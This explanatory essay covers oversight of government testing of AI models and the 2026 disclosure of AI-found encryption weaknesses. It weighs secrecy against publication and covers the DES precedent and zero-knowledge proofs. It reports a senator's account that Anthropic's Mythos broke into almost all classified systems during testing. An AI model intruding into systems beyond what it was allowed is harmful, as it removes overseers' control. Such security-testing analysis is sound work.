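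Members of Congress sometimes make public what officials tell them. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, who sits on the Senate's intelligence committee, said at an open hearing of another committee that the NSA's director had told him Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner gave the public no way to judge this claim. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) sets it beside a milder account from an unnamed official, who told the Associated Press that the model had identified weaknesses in sensitive systems during a test. That account leaves open whether the model got into any systems.

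Congress may soon examine the testing more closely. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and their incoming committee chairs have promised investigations and subpoenas on technology, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The science and commerce committees could publicly ask CAISI whether anyone told it to stop publishing. Hickok objects that the executive order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Congress can request an audit anyway, but it needs to know enough about the testing to decide what to ask for.

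Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate and can read classified files. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether officials suppressed the NIST report for political reasons, and could publish the findings. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly silenced CAISI, is outside this check because it belongs to the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general of its own. Inspectors general also have less job security than they did. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

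Under the classification order, a requester who is refused a classified record can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of officials from several departments. In its first two decades, the panel released at least some further text in roughly seven in ten of the documents it decided. Agencies had evidently been keeping many passages secret that other officials thought safe to release. This record is a poor guide to how the panel would treat a new AI benchmark, because requesters often seek old files and choose the cases they think they can win. Appeals can also take years, and several generations of models may have been replaced by then.

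The panel can't currently help with the framework because the classification order excludes information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit. It also can't order CAISI to publish an unclassified assessment. Officials must give a reason and set an end date when they classify a document, but not when they quietly leave an unclassified one unpublished.

The remaining option is the courts. In Protect Democracy's case, a judge could read the 60 pages privately and decide whether the exemptions apply. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November. Even a complete victory would reveal nothing about CAISI's test results, because the only part of the Commerce Department in the suit is its export-control bureau. Anyone who wanted those results, or the report on the 139 weaknesses, would have to make a separate request to NIST and sue if it refused. NIST could reasonably remove the methods, but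 it would have to justify its other cuts to a judge. A requester also has to know roughly which records to ask for, and the public knows about the NIST exercise only because people spoke to WIRED.

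## The encryption weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

The NSA and CAISI test unreleased AI models, largely in private, and also receive private reports from developers. According to VandeHei, who names no sources, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the two agencies in the summer of 2026 that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The public learned of this in December and still doesn't know which systems are weak.

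Most secure connections depend on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message but only the holder of a private key can open it. It relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. The widely used RSA system, for example, depends on the fact that a computer can instantly multiply two large prime numbers but would take impractically long to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography, also widely used, relies on a different problem. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that use other mathematics, and organisations are gradually migrating to them.

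### From private reports to a public statement

Some of the early events come from press reports that cite unnamed people.

- Some weeks before the rumours of late November, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, takes this from the New York Times and adds that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed it.
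- 27 November: the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had concrete information about a major result on its way from the AI companies. According to a Russian news report, *Ведущие криптографы мира создали группу реагирования на взломы криптосистем* (2026), he said this result would not directly endanger systems in use. He had also heard of more dangerous discoveries but couldn't confirm them.
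- 28 November: the cryptocurrency platform Coinbase said the rumours were mainly about a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. It had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate threat, reports Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).
- 30 November: Anthropic published theoretical attacks on the new post-quantum standards, which are separate from the secret findings.
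- 2 December: the NSA said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in current use. It also signed a milder statement with two other agencies, and eight technology companies endorsed the advice to migrate.
- 3 December: Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and "valid".
- 5 December: OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses.

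In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

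Without those dates, outsiders can't check how prompt the reports were or how long the government took to warn anyone. If the private talks did begin in the summer, operators waited more than two months for a warning. But the first talks may have been about the models' general progress rather than a particular weakness. The statement also doesn't reveal whether the two companies found the same weakness.

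### The two statements of 2 December

The NSA addressed its own warning to operators and suppliers of sensitive military and intelligence networks. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The NSA issued the second statement, for industry and government generally, with the national cyber director's office and the federal cybersecurity agency. They said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in current use.

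Both can be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, and military secrets need protection for longer than most messages. But "not immediate and widespread" is poorly worded, because it would still be accurate if a few systems were in immediate danger. The agencies could have written "neither immediate nor widespread" if they meant that.

Readers came away with very different impressions. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) says in its summary that the government saw no immediate threat "but its own NSA disagrees", although the NSA had signed both statements. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) goes well beyond the NSA's statement that the discoveries "impact the security" of some systems.

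Experts were also trying to interpret the limited information available. The cryptography developer Filippo Valsorda said such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual", while Joseph Hall of Quantum Secure Encryption stressed that the government was not saying encryption was broken. Both spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

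Gongora reports in *Digital security* that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told people to "assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" was affected. But Faisal reports that nobody had broken RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. These accounts may be compatible, since a weakness can justify replacing a system years before anyone can use it to read a message. An operator who saw only one account would still be missing important information.

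The uncertainty also affected markets. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. On 5 December, an unnamed US official tried to calm people by saying that bank accounts were not being drained and nobody needed to hoard food. Cryptocurrency projects had begun reacting before any company confirmed anything. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation doubled the team that protects its protocol in the last week of November. Blockchains don't use RSA, but Bitcoin uses elliptic curves, so Bitcoin owners couldn't tell whether the findings concerned them.

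VandeHei writes that the NSA published its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. That may be why the messages of 2 December were poorly coordinated. By 5 December the White House was circulating the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

### Anthropic's published attacks

Much of the confusion came from timing. On the Monday, Anthropic published attacks on the new standards, and on the Wednesday the NSA urged everyone to adopt those standards as soon as possible. A reader could easily have thought the NSA was reacting to the papers and giving exactly the wrong advice.

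The four papers concern lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic's models found new methods that a quantum computer could use against them, but the attack would take far too many operations to be practical. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, said in IT Pro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that it would take well over 2^1000 quantum operations. The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, while common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about 80.

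A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery, and the companies confirmed on 5 December that the two were unrelated. The published attacks target the new standards and would need an impossibly large quantum computer. The secret weaknesses are in older systems that people use now, and neither the companies nor the agencies have said what equipment an attacker would need to exploit them.

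Anthropic had also published cryptographic findings in July. Claude Mythos Preview helped find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Publication was easy to justify because HAWK was still experimental and the disclosure kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

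### Who knew what

By early December, people's knowledge of the secret findings varied greatly.

| Who | What they knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own findings in full | Protect their own systems first and decide, with the government, what to publish |
| US agencies | The companies' reports and the NSA's own tests | Ask for a pause, bring in other companies and warn operators |
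| Briefed companies | Some details that they could not share | Speed up their own migration, which also protects their customers |
| Britain's cyber agency | At least that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use | Advise British organisations and review their deadlines |
| Other governments | The public statements; any private briefings remain undisclosed | Pass on the advice to migrate |
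| Independent cryptographers | Rumours and the public statements | Review published papers |
| System operators | That they should migrate, but not which algorithms were weak | Find old encryption, replace it and isolate what they can't replace |
| The public | That officials saw no immediate and widespread threat | Install updates |

The NSA had been running its own tests for months. KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026), a German account of the New York Times report, adds that the agency was using AI to examine encryption standards and keeping the results secret. OpenAI had reportedly restricted internal access to its cryptography research before the NSA asked for a pause.

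The government has not published a list of the companies it briefed. Prince said that Cloudflare was one of them. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote in a post quoted by the Associated Press, adding that it was "a big deal" but that he couldn't yet give all the details. The eight companies that endorsed the NSA's advice were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, but their endorsement doesn't show that all of them had seen the findings.

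Briefing Cloudflare early makes sense because it handles encrypted connections for many websites and can upgrade them centrally. It brought its migration target forward to 2027, according to KIberblick. A hospital that runs its own servers can't rely on Cloudflare to replace them, and it had to wait for the public warning.

The better-informed organisations have also given outsiders mixed signals about urgency. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had planned to migrate over several years, now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Britain still aims to migrate its highest-priority services by 2031 and everything else by 2035. In CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, said that this timetable was under review but "sufficient", and that post-quantum encryption already protected 70% of British internet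 traffic.

The dates may differ for reasons that have little to do with the findings. AI companies have fairly modern software and are obvious targets for spies, while a national timetable has to include old hospital equipment and power stations. But an operator can't tell from these dates whether 2031 is soon enough.

### The argument for keeping the attacks secret

A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it learns how. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Migration protects future messages but not those already copied, so even a perfect fix would not undo all the damage.

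The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for judging this risk. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years migration will take, and z the number of years until an attack becomes practical. If x + y is greater than z, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret.

Suppose, with invented dates, that a clinic needs to keep patients' records secret for 30 years and will finish migrating in 2031, five years from now. If an attack becomes practical in 2036, then x + y is 35 and z is 10. Anyone who copied the clinic's traffic before 2031 could read it from 2036, when the latest of those records would still be sensitive for another 25 years. If publication made the attack practical in 2028, spies could read the copied records eight years earlier. They could also read the clinic's messages almost as soon as they were sent, for the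 three years until it finished migrating.

The deadlines used for software flaws are a poor fit for weaknesses in encryption. A software maker can fix a flaw in 30 or 90 days, but the NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The National Academies explain that switching to post-quantum encryption requires replacing a vast amount of software and some hardware. In June 2026, President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to prepare faster.

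How long the attacks need to stay secret depends on whether the weaknesses affect digital signatures, encryption or both. A signature proves who sent a message or authorised a payment. A way of forging an old kind of signature is mostly useless once everyone has stopped accepting it, so the companies could publish the attack then. But an attack on encryption could expose stored messages for decades afterwards. The US classification system would require a date or event that ends the secrecy, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not named one.

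The risk of theft is another reason to limit the number of readers. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, told CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that AI companies need to secure their models "like the national security assets they've become". A small team that coordinates with the NSA would be easier to guard than a whole research department, but its members would have fewer colleagues who could find mistakes in their work.

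### The argument against

Secrecy works for less time if rivals can make the same discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic both say this, noting that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. If the two companies found the same weakness within months of each other, a third group probably could too.

If five other groups each had an independent 20% chance of finding an attack in any year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 67% after one year (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% after two. Secrecy would then give a fast-moving organisation a useful head start but do little for one that plans to finish in 2035. The true chance could be far lower, since few groups may have models as capable as the unreleased ones.

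Operators also complain, reasonably, that they can't judge how urgent the problem is. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the joint agency statement doesn't identify the affected systems or give timelines or technical requirements. The NSA advised organisations to list where they use cryptography and to update their servers, according to Tom's Guide's *NSA delivers bombshell warning over ‘significant threat’ to online safety*. It also told operators to isolate and monitor systems they couldn't fix immediately.

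The best answer to this complaint is that operators can start without knowing the details, because they need to move to the same standards whichever old system is weak. But a hospital with 400 old devices and money to replace 100 this year has to pick which ones, and it might choose differently if only elliptic curves were weak than if only RSA were. The agencies could tell the hospital which system is weak without revealing the attack, although this would also show rivals where to look. That attention hazard is less serious here because Prince has already named both systems.

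Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, argued in November that uncertainty "does real damage" because it makes it harder to decide which systems to trust and may drive people away from good ones. He wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, enough computing time to use them, and reports of attacks that failed. Failed attacks are good evidence that a system is strong. Reporting them could also save a rival some wasted effort, but that seems a minor harm compared with leaving every user to guess which systems are secure.

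His proposal follows from how cryptographers normally decide what to trust. Nobody can prove that RSA is secure, but people trust it because experts have spent decades trying to break it in public and have mostly failed. OpenAI and Anthropic accept this principle and used it to defend their continued testing. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But secret tests can't give outsiders much confidence, because they don't know which systems the models attacked or how thorough the attacks were.

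Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats that passage as a sign that the companies have continued their encryption tests despite the NSA's request. The passage is weak evidence, since the companies were paraphrasing Goldwasser and didn't mention the request. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused. If the NSA made the request, it should explain what counts as acceptable research, because a company that stops testing its models may unknowingly release one that can break encryption.

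### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

On 29 November, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Peikert and Lyubashevsky. They offer advice on how to disclose a break in encryption, tell the people affected and prepare for later breaks.

The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and some readers took it as a hint that Anthropic was about to announce a breakthrough. Weis replied that the group was independent and that he had not meant to hint at anything. One of its members, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, had said the same day that some of the speculation about AI was overblown and some was "flat out wrong".

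The group's first known assessment was of Anthropic's lattice papers. Some members, including Lyubashevsky, agreed with Anthropic that the attack was far from practical. The group worked as intended in this case, because the papers were public and it could quickly give operators a second opinion. Lyubashevsky had a stake in the result because his employer developed the algorithms behind both standards, but he also knows them extremely well, and the British agency reached the same conclusion.

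Reviewing a secret finding would be much harder. According to Mediasat, the group had not explained at its launch how it would choose cases or publish its conclusions, or whether it had any formal authority. Its members come from the United States, Europe and Asia and serve in a personal capacity. That makes the group more credible abroad, but the NSA may be reluctant to show a dangerous attack to people without American security clearances. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has given the group the December findings.

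Checking also takes time. Claude developed its improved attack on weakened AES in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Whitehouse called the secret discovery "valid" without saying who had checked it or how. If even three members of the group reviewed the full argument and said so publicly, other governments and operators would have a much better reason to believe him.

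### What IBM and the NSA knew in the 1970s

Cryptographers have kept a powerful attack secret before. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977, and banks soon used it widely. IBM would not explain how it had chosen some of the cipher's internal tables, and many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

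The tables in fact made DES stronger. By 1974, IBM's team had discovered a technique now called differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the results differ. The team designed DES to resist it. The NSA already knew the technique, and after discussions with the agency, IBM kept it secret. Don Coppersmith, a DES designer, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead in the field.

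The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990, after it had been secret for about 16 years. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, which makes sense if its designers had known about it.

IBM's knowledge of differential cryptanalysis made people who used DES safer, even though they didn't know about the method. Designers elsewhere lacked this knowledge, and in 1987 researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher, FEAL, that turned out to be highly vulnerable to it. The suspicion about the DES tables also lasted for years, because IBM could not clear it up without revealing the method.

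The experts who worked in secret had protected DES well against an attack that nobody else knew, but they left its keys too short, at 56 bits. Outside critics complained from the start about the key length, which anyone could see in the published standard. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in under three days.

The precedent gives only limited support for secrecy in 2026. IBM could protect everyone by changing one design before anyone used it, so users had nothing to do. The weaknesses that AI found are in systems already running on a vast number of machines, and each operator has to act. A discovery is also unlikely to stay secret for sixteen years when several companies have models that can look for it.

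The NSA also has a trust problem. In 2013 cryptographers suspected that somebody had deliberately weakened an algorithm in a NIST standard, and press reports pointed to the NSA. A NIST advisory board that was asked to review how the institute develops standards called for more in-house experts and clearer procedures for openness. Operators may remember the suspicion when the NSA urges them to adopt new standards because of evidence they can't see. Anthropic's lattice papers help somewhat because they are a serious public attempt to break those standards. The NSA's advice also works against its interest in reading foreign messages, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

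### Proving that an attack exists without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Goldwasser invented the idea with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s. Such a proof could let a company convince outsiders that it has an attack without showing them how the attack works.

In a small example, Anna claims to know a secret number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The secret is 10, since 10 × 10 is 100, which is 77 plus 23. She wants to convince Ben that she knows the number without telling him what it is.

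1. Anna picks a random number, say 6, and sends Ben its square, 36.
2. Ben tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for the random number and checks that its square is 36.
3. If it lands tails, he asks for the random number multiplied by the secret, which is 60. He checks that 60 × 60 leaves the same remainder as 36 × 23. Both leave 58.
4. They repeat this with a new random number each time.

An impostor who doesn't know the secret can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so has a 50% chance of passing each round. The chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is less than one in a million. Ben never learns the secret, because he sees either 6 or 60 and would need both to work it out. With a number as small as 77 he could try every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

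Modern versions can prove a claim about a hidden computer program, for example that it gives correct answers within a certain number of steps. They can therefore establish more than the hashes in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, which can't show that a finding is correct.

Google used such a proof in March 2026. Its quantum computing team estimated that a future machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography within minutes. The team withheld its improved design for the key calculation but published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a design of the stated size, and that this design worked on a large set of test inputs. Boneh, who later joined the review group, co-wrote the paper. The proof did not cover the team's assumptions about future hardware, which readers still had to judge.

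The following month, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof of better figures than Google's, without having a better design, by exploiting bugs in the program that checked the hidden design. Google fixed the program, and its own result remained valid. Even if the mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof is sound, someone still has to check that the software proves what its authors claim.

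OpenAI and Anthropic did not include a proof of this kind in their December statement. If they could already break real keys, they wouldn't need one, because an independent expert could give them a fresh key and see whether they broke it. VandeHei's account suggests that they have a method that would need far more computing power than they have used. In that case, they might prove that it works on smaller keys within a stated number of steps, and cryptographers could debate how much more computing power full-sized keys would need.

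A useful proof has to establish a specific claim, such as that a hidden method breaks a certain system a thousand times faster than any published one. Operators could use that claim to set priorities, but a rival who saw it would learn that the method exists and roughly how good it is. The companies could reduce this risk by giving the proof only to the review group and foreign cyber agencies. A recipient who leaked it would reveal the claim but not the attack, so the companies could safely share the proof with far more people than they could trust with the method itself.
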